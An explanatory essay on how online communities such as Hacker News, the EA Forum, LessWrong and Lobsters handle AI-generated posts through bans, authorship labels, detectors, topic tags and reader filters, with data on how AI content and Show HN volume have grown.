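Hacker News has a similar division but no disclosure rule. As of July 2026, its ban covered text that members post on the site but not the articles they link to. The argument from conversation partly explains this, because nobody expects whoever wrote a linked article to reply in the comments. But the testimony argument also applies to the articles, which members vote on, since a made-up account of running a start-up misleads readers just as much in an article as in a comment.

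dang's impression was that most members didn't want to read generated articles, or at least discounted them. He kept a list of their reactions to send to authors who asked why members had flagged their work. He also planned to have members give a reason when they flag a post, with suspected AI generation as one of the choices. When someone asked whether that would make generated articles a flaggable offence, he replied that he didn't know for sure yet, but agreed that it would follow from what he had said.

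## The case for labelling generated posts and leaving the choice to readers

An authorship label, which tells readers how much of a post a model wrote, might suit both people who would judge posts by quality alone and people who would keep generated text out. Those who want only human writing can skip the labelled posts, and everyone else can ignore the labels. On the EA Forum, a supporter of labels introduced the comparison with food ingredients, writing that the aim was to help people make informed decisions, whether or not AI writing is any good.

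### The EA Forum's "liberal" option

Toby Tremlett and a colleague, Francis, set out this view in a policy posted on the EA Forum on 7 May 2026. Moderators make low-quality posts less visible and make sure readers know when a model wrote the text, but readers decide whether to read it. Tremlett and Francis describe this as a "liberal" option between leaving everything to votes and an "authoritarian" ban, which would take posts off the front page if a detector estimated that a model wrote them. They rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful for getting their ideas across and some readers don't mind the result.

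The first version of the policy required authors to disclose generated text at the top of the post. A member called Austin objected that an essay's first line should draw readers in or tell them something useful. Tremlett answered that people who learned halfway through that they were reading generated text might already have wasted a lot of time. Another member, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought that a notice there looked like a warning, and that some authors would avoid it by working in ways that made their posts worse. Tremlett thought this would be rare, but confirmed that he had wanted to slightly discourage the use of AI for final drafts. That aim fits badly with the comparison to food, since ingredient lists aren't meant to put people off.

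Disclosure then went wrong in two ways. Some authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notices they didn't need. Others falsely claimed to have heavily edited their low-effort posts. This did more harm because it encouraged people to read posts the policy was meant to help them avoid.

On 3 July 2026 the moderators dropped the requirement. The forum's software now runs every post through Pangram, a commercial detector, and assigns one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Each result covers a band of scores, so the moderators don't have to rely on Pangram being completely accurate. They set the boundaries cautiously and expect some posts with a small amount of AI writing to go unlabelled. Authors can see their label in advance by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. If they disagree with it, they can email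 the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

The software doesn't label comments or "quick takes", the forum's short informal posts, though the moderators would like authors to disclose AI use there. In July, readers couldn't yet filter posts by label, but the moderators were considering an option to hide AI-assisted ones. One daily reader has since asked for the labels to appear in the list of all posts. Someone who sees a label only after opening a post can skip reading it, but still has to work through a long list of titles.

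The moderators also still move low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page, which removes nearly all the fully generated ones. The choice left to front-page readers is therefore mostly about posts that a person and a model wrote together.

### Marked passages on LessWrong

LessWrong requires labels on passages instead of whole posts. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed established members to use a model as a writing assistant if they vouched for everything in the result and added significant value of their own. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, enough time to read the text five times at 250 words a minute. They also had to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". First-time writers could not use any generated text.

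Members who didn't want to do this work could put generated text in a labelled section that stayed folded until a reader opened it. The text inside didn't have to meet the site's quality standards, as long as the post made sense without it.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of these rules in March 2026. In it, the site's team admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban on using models, and they had enforced it fairly consistently on new members but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Authors must now put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model, or in a collapsible section.

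| Must go in a marked block or folded section | May stay in the main text |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | Human text that a model lightly edited |
| Human text that a model substantially edited | Human text using facts or arguments found with a model's help |
| Model text that a human then edited | Code |

Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong, put the line between light and heavy editing somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. A detector automatically rejects posts if the text outside the marked blocks scores too high, and this now applies to established members as well as new ones. A new member's post will probably not be approved if it consists mostly of marked blocks, so LessWrong leaves less of the choice to readers than the EA Forum does.

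The team's reason is the argument from testimony. A reader who asks why an author is so confident about a claim may learn that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident at all. Neel Nanda, who researches how language models work internally, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his own widely read posts. He dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. Nanda said he would expect a marked block to contain slop, and suggested that authors choose from a range of tags showing how much a model had contributed.

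A moderator replied that labelling a post "50% AI written" would achieve almost none of the policy's aims. People on LessWrong often write sentences like "I was surprised by X", and readers can't tell from a label on the whole post which of those sentences describe something the author felt. This is a good reason to prefer blocks when the author and the model wrote separate passages. Blocks don't help much with a text like Nanda's, where both may have contributed to the same sentence.

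Nanda then offered to state that he stood by each post as much as if he had written it himself. The moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and said even many highly rated members got it wrong. But the moderators told Nanda that their detector had not flagged any of his posts, and that light editing of a dictated draft needed no block. Nanda suggested rewording the policy to make this clear.

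Many readers also didn't notice the blocks. The announcement included one as a demonstration, with Claude's text in a slightly different typeface under a small heading. One reader almost complained that the site's team had broken their own rule by leaving Claude's text unmarked. The people who run Gwern's website had tried a similar change of typeface to mark editors' insertions, but gave it up because they often missed it themselves. LessWrong's designers had made the blocks subtle on purpose, so that curious readers could find out who wrote a passage without the marking disturbing everyone else. Some readers, though, wanted the reminder throughout the block.

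### Large platforms and the law

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked at what 40 popular social media platforms tell users about generated material of all kinds. Between April and June 2025 they collected 2,518 web pages, including terms of service, help pages and official blogs, and picked out the passages on content that users post.

| What the platforms' pages contain | Platforms (of 40) |
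|---|---|
| Any explicit rules on AI-generated content | 27 |
| Disclosure or labelling | 18 |
| Education or controls for users | 17 |
| A definition of AI-generated content or related terms | 9 |

These counts are over a year old and cover stated rules, which a platform may not follow. Platforms' definitions of AI-generated content also conflict. TikTok's covers images, video and audio "generated or modified by deep- or machine-learning processes", but doesn't mention text. Pixiv, a site for illustrators, uses the term only where "all or most of the production process is carried out by AI". If an artist retouches the background of a drawing with AI, the drawing is AI-generated by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's.

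Fourteen of the platforms had rules about when users should disclose AI. On six, including YouTube and TikTok, the rules focused on realistic material that could fool someone. Medium, a site for essays, is closer to the forums. It requires authors to disclose generated text but exempts grammar checks, help with outlines and fact-checking. Thirteen platforms said they applied labels automatically, but Gao and colleagues found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, described how to appeal against a wrong label. The EA Forum treats its authors better on appeals than most of the large platforms did.

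Chinese law goes furthest. Since September 2025 it has required labels on all kinds of generated content, including text, that people share publicly online. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant European Union laws in detail. One of them, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks, such as those to elections and public health. The act lists prominent labels on deepfakes (generated or altered images, audio or video that people could take for real) as one way to do this, but doesn't require them.

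The EU's AI Act applies to the people who make and use AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI have had to mark its output in machine-readable form, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. People who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this unless they act in a purely personal capacity. A separate rule covers generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Little of this would require a European forum to label an ordinary member's essay.

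Large platforms also miss much of what they try to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded material from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard marks that identified them as generated, yet the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. Labelling is harder for forums because text copied from a chatbot into a post loses any such file data, so they have to rely on the author's word or on a detector.

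### How labels affect trust and engagement

Labels seem to make people trust a text slightly less. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults an article that looked like a BBC News page. It was about universal basic income, a proposal to pay everyone a regular sum. For about half of them, chosen at random, the article ended with an AI icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

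Participants who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy. The label had no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy or on their concern about misinformation online.

The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI. Among participants who first read a short explanation of it, the label lowered accuracy ratings less than it did among the others. The effect may therefore have weakened as people became familiar with the technology, although two more years of slop could have strengthened it. Because the label came at the end, Wang and colleagues measured how people judge a text they have already read. Their design couldn't test whether a label helps people decide what to read, which is the purpose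 of a label on a forum.

Authors may lose some trust too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how to credit AI in social media posts, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Self-disclosure would therefore penalise honest authors but not dishonest ones, which is much the same problem that Torvalds saw in rules for Linux contributors. Automatic labels reduce this unfairness because authors can't avoid them by keeping quiet, but they don't remove the penalty for someone who has used a model carefully.

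The evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which labels made no significant difference to how much people said they would engage with posts, while Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two that found engagement can fall. They also cite research suggesting that labelling some posts can make people more likely to believe misleading generated posts that are unlabelled. This is a risk on the EA Forum, where the moderators expect to miss some AI writing and comments never get labels, so a missing label doesn't always mean that a person wrote the text.

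Forum members describe stronger reactions than the 4% drop in the British survey. On The Motte, a forum for debating divisive political subjects, the moderators agreed that members should label generated content and take responsibility for it. In the thread announcing this, *Rule Change Discussion*, one member called hiding AI output behind a spoiler tag "an invitation for me to skip it". Supporters of labels intend them to give readers that choice. Another member expected that if people disclosed using AI, others would argue about that instead of the post, and that if disclosure wasn't expected, members would accuse one another of using AI secretly.

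The EA Forum member titotal argued that honest authors are still better off with a label. Generated spam is so common online that readers who notice unexplained signs of AI will assume the post is spam, even if the author only used a model to translate it. On this view, a labelled post should be compared with one that readers already suspect, whereas the British survey compared a labelled article with an unlabelled one that few people had reason to doubt.

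### Whose words and whose research

The main objection to the EA Forum's labels is that they depend on who drafted the words, which may not be what makes a post bad. Brad West, a member who often develops posts with a model, argued that the labels miss many bad uses of AI and apply to many good ones. In his examples, an author who accepts a model's false research findings and rewrites them in their own words gets no label, while an author who checks the research and reasoning, then revises the wording with a model until it is clear, gets one.

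NickLaing, another member, replied that he cared less about how people did their research, since votes would sort good arguments from bad. But he couldn't tell from votes whose words he was reading, and he thought he had a right to know. He compared an unlabelled post to one whose author had used a research assistant's sentences without saying so. Another member, Dawn Drescher, pointed out that busy senior researchers often talk through their ideas and leave a junior colleague to write them up, and asked why AI ghostwriting deserved more attention than human ghostwriting. NickLaing thought human ghostwriting was wrong too.

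His answer justifies the label for readers who want to hear from a person, but it relies on votes to deal with bad research. The moderators introduced the policy partly because they didn't trust votes to catch polished but empty posts, and a made-up statistic in an author's own prose would be at least as hard for voters to spot.

Drafting and thinking are also harder to separate than West's examples suggest. NickLaing (2026) asked members for their limits in a February post, *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, and put his own at about 30%. Evander H. answered 80% in a comment he had drafted with Claude, calling words "the delivery mechanism" for ideas. NickLaing asked whether he really believed this or whether the AI had slightly warped his view. Evander H. replied in his own words that there were other things to consider and that he had been "wrong and influenced by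 Claude!" He had disclosed the model's help and taken responsibility for every word, yet the comment still overstated what he thought.

In the same thread, Jeff Kaufman said he hated writing a careful reply to a post and then learning that the author hadn't meant what it said and hadn't properly checked the AI's output. Labelling the post as AI-drafted would at least have warned him.

It wouldn't have warned him about West's other author, who believes a model's mistakes and retells them. A commenter on LessWrong's new policy thought this case mattered more and wanted authors to mark any facts they had taken from a model without verifying. Someone answered that this was ordinary bad research, no different from trusting a poor source found through Google. The commenter partly agreed, but thought many people overestimate how reliable their models are, which leads to more confident mistakes than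 before. No detector can tell from a post whether its author looked up the sources, so a label for unchecked facts would depend on authors' disclosures, which the EA Forum gave up on after two months.

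## The case for topic tags and blocklists

A topic tag shows what a post is about. Anyone who opens the post can check that, so the tag doesn't depend on authors being honest about how they wrote it. Readers who are tired of AI can hide posts about it while people who enjoy the subject keep reading. On sites without tags, readers can get a similar result from a blocklist of words, websites or accounts.

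### How tags work on Lobsters

Only administrators can create or edit the tags that submitters choose from, according to the setup instructions for the Lobsters software. Other members can suggest different tags for a story, and the site changes the story's tags if enough people make the same suggestion. Mazurek explains in *Lobste.rs* that accounts less than 70 days old can't make suggestions or use certain tags that often attract off-topic posts.

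On Lobsters, a reader can hide a subject by ticking its tag on a page of filters. The site then leaves every story with that tag off the reader's front page and fills the space with the next stories down. Other readers' pages don't change. Visitors without an account can also filter tags, though they have to set the filters again on each device. In *I have wanted this for 25 years*, the site's administrator, Peter Bhat Harkins (pushcx, 2026), said he couldn't name another site that gives logged-out visitors this kind of control.

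A filter only helps on the pages where the software applies it. In *Filtered tags still show up on feed* (April 2026), a member who had hidden both of the site's AI tags, "ai" and "vibecoding", complained that stories with those tags still appeared on the page of the week's top stories. The tags even had a dashed border to show that the member had hidden them. A change to apply filters on those pages came up on the stream in late May, according to pushcx's log, *Streaming*.

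### The origin of the "vibecoding" tag

Around 2023, someone proposed that Lobsters add a tag for language models, separate from the general "ai" tag. pushcx put off the decision for six months because he couldn't tell whether the models were a passing fashion, and then nobody raised it again.

pushcx returned to the subject in a stream in April 2025, after a thread asking users of the text editor Neovim about their AI tools turned into a quarrel over who was the better programmer. The stream's title, *Six AI coding tools you'll get cancer without in 2025*, parodies clickbait. During the stream, he went through the latest stories tagged "ai" and counted 10 or 11 about AI coding tools on each page of about 25, or roughly 40%.

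Those stories also started most of the arguments. One got 46 comments and another got 37, while an article he liked, about an AI model struggling with a Pokémon game, got one comment. He concluded that coding tools were "the thing that people get mad about and want to filter out".

Most tags on the site are one or two words long, so "LLM coding tools" was too long. The term "vibe coding" was only two months old, but people who used the tools had adopted it, Wikipedia had an article on it and the publisher O'Reilly was advertising a book. pushcx named the tag "vibecoding" and filed it under tools, alongside the text editors Vim and Emacs. One viewer hoped that people who hated the subject would find the name annoying enough to hide the tag.

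Each tag on Lobsters can also have a modifier that raises or lowers its stories in the ranking for everyone. pushcx considered giving the new tag the site's usual mild penalty of 0.25. Because the ranking formula counts 22 hours of age as one unit, this would have ranked every vibecoding story as if it were about five and a half hours older. He decided the penalty didn't reflect his opinion and left the modifier at zero. He planned to encourage people who disliked the subject to hide the tag.

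New members can't use the tag. If they try, they see an error message warning that they can be banned for omitting an appropriate tag to get around the restriction. Some still resubmit the same story thirty seconds later without the tag, which also gets it past everyone's filters. On a February 2026 stream, *What's the over-under on this being vibecoded?*, pushcx said he had spent a chunk of his day banning people for this. He suspected they weren't reading the message, because they had learned from years of badly made web forms to change the smallest thing and try again.

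### Narrower tags, combinations and weights

Hiding a whole tag can remove posts a reader wants to see. Someone in the Lobsters chat room almost missed an interesting project because they had hidden the tag for its programming language, apparently Go. Other readers want to hide posts about generative AI but still see posts about older kinds, such as the rule-based programs now called "good old-fashioned AI". In January 2026, viewers asked pushcx to split the "ai" tag this way.

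He was reluctant because he wants a submitter to know "in two seconds", from a description of seven or eight words, whether a tag fits. He thought most people on the site didn't know the current techniques well enough to sort them. He had also avoided the name "LLM" because he expected it to stop being a useful distinction within a year or two.

Another approach is to hide stories that have a certain combination of tags. In February 2026 a stranger sent Lobsters code that would let a reader write up to 15 rules, each listing two to five tags. The site would hide a story only if it had all the tags in a rule. For example, someone could hide stories tagged with both JavaScript and culture and still see other stories with either tag.

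Filtering by combinations of tags could have served some of the vibecoding tag's purpose. A viewer of the 2025 stream guessed that finding every story with both the "ai" and "programming" tags would be 70 to 80% of the work of moving old stories to the new tag. But the code for the feature ran to 1,200 lines, and nobody had discussed it with pushcx beforehand. Pushcx suspected that the contributor had vibe-coded it, and was wary of such code because it may not be copyrightable. Readers can get the same effect with uBlock Origin, a browser extension best known for blocking adverts. One of pushcx's streams in November 2025 covered a rule that hides stories tagged with both Go and programming language theory.

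*Forum update tags are live go use them* explains that EA Forum readers who don't want to hide a topic completely can set its tag to "reduced", so its posts appear less often. LessWrong, which shares its software with the EA Forum, also lets each reader raise, lower or hide a topic in their own list of posts. When it expanded its tags, moderators chose six core ones, including AI, to cover most of what people wrote. Members vote on how relevant a tag is to each post, and those votes help order the posts on the tag's page, according to *[Site Meta] Feature Update*.

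If a site used a weight to halve the score of every AI post for one reader, each post would rank as if it were 6.6 hours older under the Lobsters formula (22 × log₁₀ 2). The most popular AI posts would still reach that reader's front page, but for less time, and many moderately popular ones wouldn't reach it.

### Filters that readers run themselves

Personal filters are older than the web. In the 1980s, readers of Usenet, a network of discussion groups, began keeping "killfiles", which listed authors and subject lines for their software to skip. Some later programs used scores instead, so a reader could move a subject lower in the list of posts without hiding it.

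Hacker News has resisted adding tags, so its readers have built their own. drx's 2011 post *Filter Hacker News by tags (70K past URLs and hourly sync)* announced an outside site that copied over stories with at least 10 points and took their tags from Delicious, a service where people saved and labelled bookmarks. Readers could, for example, follow Linux and mathematics and block Facebook and the iPhone. A later browser extension, histre's *Hacker News Tags*, uses AI to assign tags, which readers could use to avoid stories about AI.

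Other extensions filter by keyword. With *Stop seeing HN stories on offending topics*, readers enter a comma-separated list of words, and the extension removes matching stories whenever the page loads. This leaves a shorter page, because the extension can't fetch replacements from the site.

Keyword filters identify topics only roughly. A filter that matches the letters "ai" anywhere would hide stories about email and maintainers, and one that matches "AI" only as a whole word would miss "What I learned from a month with Claude". The Firefox extension *Hacker News filter* (zeraye, 2025) uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that can specify whole words and alternatives, but someone still has to add the name of each new model.

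Keeping a list of AI websites up to date is too much work for most individuals, so volunteers publish lists that others can load into a blocker such as uBlock Origin. Kagi, a paid search engine, introduced a similar system called SlopStop in late 2025. Users report search results they think are AI slop, and Kagi reviews the reports and ranks offending sites lower.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders run labelling services. All users get the site's default moderation and can subscribe to other services, as the technology writer White notes in *Activity tagged "content moderation"*. A service attaches labels to posts or accounts, and each subscriber chooses whether to hide items with a given label, see a warning or ignore the label. Labels can be about anything. One service, which delighted the programmer Willison, labels British public figures with the private school they attended.

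| Tool | What it matches | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobsters tag filter | Tags from a fixed list | Administrators create the tags and members apply them |
| Usenet killfile | Authors and subject lines | The reader |
| Keyword filter | Words or patterns, usually in titles | The reader |
| uBlock Origin rule | Parts of a web page, including tags | The reader |
| Shared list of AI sites | Website addresses | Volunteers |
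| Kagi's SlopStop | Reported pages and sites | Kagi, using reports from its users |
| Bluesky labels | Labels on posts and accounts | Whoever runs the labelling service |

SlopStop and lists of AI sites target a text's source rather than its subject, and a Bluesky service could do the same. Subscribers therefore have to trust someone else's judgement about which sites or accounts publish AI slop. Readers who use a killfile or a keyword filter choose what to block themselves, so they are responsible for anything they miss.

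### One site, different tastes

Voting produces a single ranking for readers who want different things. Suppose 12 of the 30 stories on a front page are about AI, and a reader enjoys one in ten of those and four in ten of the rest. That reader will enjoy about 8 of the 30. If they hide the AI stories, 12 stories from further down the ranking take their place. Even if the reader enjoys only three in ten of these, the total rises to about 11.

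An enthusiast who enjoys six in ten of the AI stories and three in ten of the others would enjoy about 13 stories on the same page. If moderators removed AI stories for everyone, that number would fall to about 9. A filter would give the first reader the same gain as removal without taking any stories from the enthusiast.

People also hide subjects that pose no obvious threat to a site. In January 2026, 434 people on Lobsters were hiding "vibecoding", and 412 were hiding PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The PHP figure surprised pushcx, who could hardly remember the last story about it. DEV, a site for programmers, introduced hidden tags in its *Changelog* with the example of a developer who works on servers and doesn't want to read about CSS, the language for styling web pages. On Tildes, a small discussion site, someone who learned how to hide politics replied, "my feed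 looks so nice now!" (*Solved how do I filter politics out of Tildes*).

Hiding a story affects only the reader who hides it, whereas a few people who flag it can push it down everyone's page. Hiding a topic may also prevent some quarrels. In July 2025, pushcx reported in *All roads that lead to Rome* that comments under vibecoding stories attracted flags at about twice the usual rate. Readers who never see those stories won't argue under them, but they also won't correct or flag the bad ones, which may then get less criticism than they deserve.

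Readers can also agree on a post's topic much more easily than on who wrote it. They can tell from a page or two that an article is about coding with Claude, but they may not be able to tell whether Claude wrote it. Members can correct a wrong topic tag without accusing the author of anything, whereas even a polite correction to an authorship label implies that the author concealed something.

Members could reasonably disagree about borderline cases, such as whether an essay about databases belongs under AI if it mentions in passing that the author used a model to write the tests. But they can all read the essay to judge its topic, whereas only the author knows how much of it a model drafted.

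### Tags that set the terms of discussion

Filters are voluntary, and some people would rather argue about AI posts than hide them. When a viewer of the 2025 stream wished that critics would hide the "ai" tag, another replied that this was "like asking my dog to not bark at the fox". The forum for Haskell, a programming language, therefore planned in 2026 to combine tags with rules about what people could say under them.

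In a thread called *(Yet another) category suggestion*, a member proposed a separate category for posts about language models, so that people who found the models abhorrent would be warned and people who used them could discuss their work without having to defend it each time. The member thought a separate forum would divide the community and duplicate a lot of work.

Someone who helps run the forum answered that they were already working on a tag. They preferred a tag because a post about a language model might still belong under announcements or learning materials. Authors would have to tag anything related to language models. Moderators would be stricter about general criticism of using models in tagged posts, but members could post that criticism in separate topics.

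Another member supported this with an analogy to smoking. If someone posts about their favourite cigarettes on a lifestyle forum, others can reasonably bring up the health risks. On a forum for cigarettes and cigars, most people would understand that they shouldn't complain under every post that smoking kills. Separate spaces benefit both people who don't want to see posts about smoking and smokers who don't want to see posts about cancer.

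This member had been using models to build a product in Haskell and hoped to show others how. Models had done well on the prototype of the user interface but were largely useless for shared libraries, where the member had gone back to writing code by hand. A post about this would interest people on both sides, but the member hesitated to write one because a recent discussion of whether Haskell's main compiler should accept generated contributions had become a "thread of doom".

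The cigar analogy is persuasive as an argument against repeating the same criticism. Someone who explains how to get better Haskell out of a model learns nothing from a tenth comment about the ethics of using one, and the critic can make the case once in a separate thread. But people who avoid cigar forums can mostly ignore what happens there, while Haskell programmers who never open a tagged post still have a stake in the practice, because they may depend on libraries that other members write with a model.

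The boundary between comments about a post and general criticism may also be hard to enforce. A commenter could easily write in one paragraph that the method in the post produces unreliable code and that all models do.

One participant doubted that moderation could keep the two groups together and expected programming communities to split into separate sites, just as Windows users and people who prefer free software often keep to their own circles. Another, who often used models but wrote code by hand when that seemed more appropriate, replied that opinions were less divided in real life and thought most people were still waiting to see how things turned out. If so, a tag suits them better than a second forum, because they can hide the tagged posts one month and read them again the next.

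### A generated post about gardening

A reader who hides AI as a topic will still see an AI-generated guide to pruning roses. Hiding the topic of roses would remove the guide, but also everything human gardeners have written about them. A blocklist of AI sites would work if the guide were on a listed site, but not if a member had pasted it into the forum.

For many people, the main problem is AI-generated content. A member of the Haskell forum thought the divide over AI was strongest on generated bug reports and code contributions, colleagues who paste AI answers into chats and emails, and people who show off vibe-coded projects. An AI tag would cover the vibe-coded projects, but it wouldn't help much with an AI answer to a question about something else, since nobody would think to tag that as a post about AI.

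*Proposal*, by a Lobsters member, argues for a separate flag for generated posts, partly so that members would stop using the vibecoding tag for them. On the Haskell forum, someone suggested tagging any thread whose opening post contains generated text, and liked this rule because it was objective and easy to define. Readers could hide the tagged threads as they would hide a topic, but the tag would describe who wrote the post rather than its subject. Someone would have to know or guess that a model wrote the guide to roses before tagging it.

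## How far volume and quality have changed

Hacker News members submitted about 940 stories a day in May 2026, about a sixth more than the roughly 800 a day over the previous decade. Volume grew much more on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new apps and gadgets, with launches rising about 17-fold between 2023 and 2026.

Submitting to Hacker News has always been quick, because a submission is usually a link to someone else's article. Launching on Product Hunt requires a product, and language models have made simple software much quicker to build. The Product Hunt figure therefore shows that people are launching far more products, but it doesn't measure demand for them.

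The Hacker News figure leaves out an unknown number of posts. Outsiders usually count stories through the site's public search service, which drops stories that go dead. If 1,500 stories arrived in a day and flags, spam filters and moderators killed 560 of them, an outsider would count 940. Members who read the new queue with dead posts visible may have seen much faster growth.

### Show HN

More than half of the visible growth is in Show HN, the part of Hacker News where members present things they have made. beekthos, in *Show HN*, a post announcing a site that counts AI headlines, reported that these posts rose from 805 a month in late 2022 to 4,199 a month in 2026. Their share of all submissions went from 3.2% to 13.4%, which implies totals of about 25,000 and 31,000 a month. Show HN therefore supplied about 3,400 of the 6,200 extra posts, while everything else on the site grew by only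 about 11%. (The later total works out at about 1,030 posts a day, a tenth more than the May figure, so the two counts don't agree exactly.)

In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge asked why, if AI made developers so productive, there was no flood of "shovelware", meaning low-quality programs published in bulk. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo writes that he found the question compelling until Pete Goldsmith counted Show HN posts and found that the monthly number had more than doubled in a year. Santo thinks even this is an underestimate, because many people promote new projects without the Show HN label.

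Show HN received about 4,800 posts in January 2026, or 15.2% of all Hacker News stories, according to *Is Show HN Dead?* (Cnops, 2026). A post starts with one point, and 37.2% of Show HN posts never got a second, compared with 26.2% of other stories. Cnops estimated that a new post stayed on Show HN's first page for 2.9 hours during the site's busiest period, when Americans were awake. The average Show HN post got 3.1 comments.

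Cnops's charts begin in February 2023, when Show HN posts did better than other submissions. Posts have since come to receive fewer comments each, which Cnops describes as discussion dying, but the total number of comments has almost certainly risen. January's 4,800 posts averaged 3.1 comments each, or about 15,000 in total. The 805 posts of a month in late 2022 would have needed more than 18 comments each to match that, and the scale on Cnops's chart stops at ten.

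### Worse projects or fewer readers

Cnops's figures don't show whether the lower scores mean that the projects are worse or that they get less attention. He blames noise and lost attention, and lists three overlooked projects that he thought were interesting.

If each person who sees a post has a 10% chance of upvoting it, and 13 people see each post, about 25% of posts get no votes (0.9^13). If only 9 people see each post, about 39% get none, even though the projects are just as good. But 13 viewers with a 7% chance of upvoting would also leave about 39% with no votes, and in that case readers like the projects less. Either change would produce a gap close to the one Cnops found between Show HN and the rest of the site.

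The rise in volume makes it plausible that each post now gets less attention. If the same readers had opened the same number of posts while submissions rose fivefold, each post would have gone from 13 readers to between two and three, and about three-quarters of posts would have received no votes. The actual share without votes was about half that, presumably because more people look at Show HN than before, or because many of its votes come from the site's general new queue, where the same posts also appear and crowding has been much milder. Crowding alone could therefore explain more than the whole decline, so it could have happened without projects getting worse, although they may have.

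If Show HN posts from 2026 still scored lower than those from 2022 after Stoddard's correction for a post's position on the page, it would mean readers liked them less. The projects could still be well made, since a useful program can leave readers with little to discuss. Hacker News member tripzilch wrote that when someone shows him a vibe-coded project he can only say "oh cool", because the answer to most questions about how it works is that the AI did it. He would rather read an article about how the person had used the model.

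In *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, Krebs examined the projects' websites instead of their votes. Many felt generic and sterile to him, so he asked designers which features suggested AI design. He drew up a list of 16 patterns from their answers, including purple colour schemes, coloured borders on boxes and rows of identical cards with an icon on top. A program then opened 1,590 recently submitted sites and checked each page's code for these patterns.

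| Patterns on the site | Number of sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 347 | 22% |
| 2 or 3 | 508 | 32% |
| 0 or 1 | 735 | 46% |

Because the checks follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgment of screenshots, anyone can repeat them and get the same answer. Krebs checked some results by hand and estimated the false positives at 5–10%. The larger problem is that he had no comparison group from before language models. Many human designers use the same fonts and ready-made components, and he remembers that before AI everything looked like Bootstrap, a popular kit for building web pages. A careful programmer who dislikes design may also write the program by hand and let a model make the website.

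Krebs didn't think the results were bad, "just uninspired". He didn't compare the patterns with votes or comments, so it is still unknown whether readers avoid sites that look generated. If they do, they may be judging pages by how they look, as midtermist12 complained readers did with essays.

### AI as a topic

The word "AI" appeared in 14.4% of new Hacker News titles in 2026, up from 10.9% in 2025, according to beekthos. The lowest monthly share in the past five years was 0.8%, in January 2022. This strict count includes "AI-powered" but not "OpenAI". A wider list that adds terms such as LLM and the names of models and companies gives 16.1% for 2025, 21.9% for 2026 and 24.8% for May 2026 alone.

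Others can easily check a count of titles, but small choices affect the result. An early version of the strict count matched the beginnings of words, so "Airport" and "Airbus" counted as AI. This made every figure about 5% too high, according to *Days Since AI*, the HN Stats page that displays the figures. Even the wider list misses stories about AI whose titles don't mention it.

AI stories make up a higher share of the front page. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf looked at the top five Hacker News stories from each day of February 2026, about 140 in all. Stories about AI took four of the five places on two days. On a third day they arguably took all five, counting a story that lcamtuf considered disguised marketing for an AI company. Only three days had no news about language models in the top five, and on each of those an AI story ranked between sixth and eighth.

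lcamtuf also ran the stories through Pangram, the detector that the EA Forum uses, and read the ones it flagged. Stories that were about AI or that AI had apparently written made up about 40% of February's list. A later update in 2026 put the combined share at roughly 60% in the first half of the month it covered and about 50% by the end.

These shares differ from the title counts for three reasons. beekthos counts everything in the new queue, including posts almost nobody opened, while lcamtuf looks only at the few stories readers pushed to the top. lcamtuf also judges what each story is about, whereas beekthos matches words in titles. Finally, lcamtuf's combined figure includes AI-generated articles on other subjects.

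Votes probably account for much of the gap. If 22% of new stories are about AI and they fill 40% of the top places, an AI story is about 2.4 times as likely as any other to reach the top ((40 ÷ 60) ÷ (22 ÷ 78)). The true ratio is probably lower, because lcamtuf's definition is broader, but it is probably still above 1. Even if many members are tired of AI, enough of them vote for AI stories to give those stories a larger share of the front page than of new submissions. Limiting submissions would do little to change how members vote.

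AI was a growing topic on Hacker News long before the recent rise in Show HN posts. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* describes how Zach Perkel, who works for an AI company, counted 24,910 stories that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. Interest in AI grew about tenfold over that time.

Whether it has peaked depends on the measure. beekthos's strict count peaked at 15.9% in February 2026, but lcamtuf's later update found more AI at the top of the front page than in February. *Every AI word of 2026, month by month* (Keser, 2026) counted mentions of 19 terms in Hacker News stories and comments. Thirteen of them peaked by April 2026. Mentions of personal agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, fell from 2,963 in February to about 450 a month. Mentions of "vibe coding" fell less, from 1,772 to 1,213.

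But terms such as "sandboxes", "evals" and "software factory" reached their highest counts in September or October. People who write about AI keep changing their vocabulary, so a count based on last year's words can fall even when people discuss AI as much as before. The word "AI" is less affected, which is a good reason to prefer the strict count for comparing years, even though it misses more stories.

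### How much text is generated

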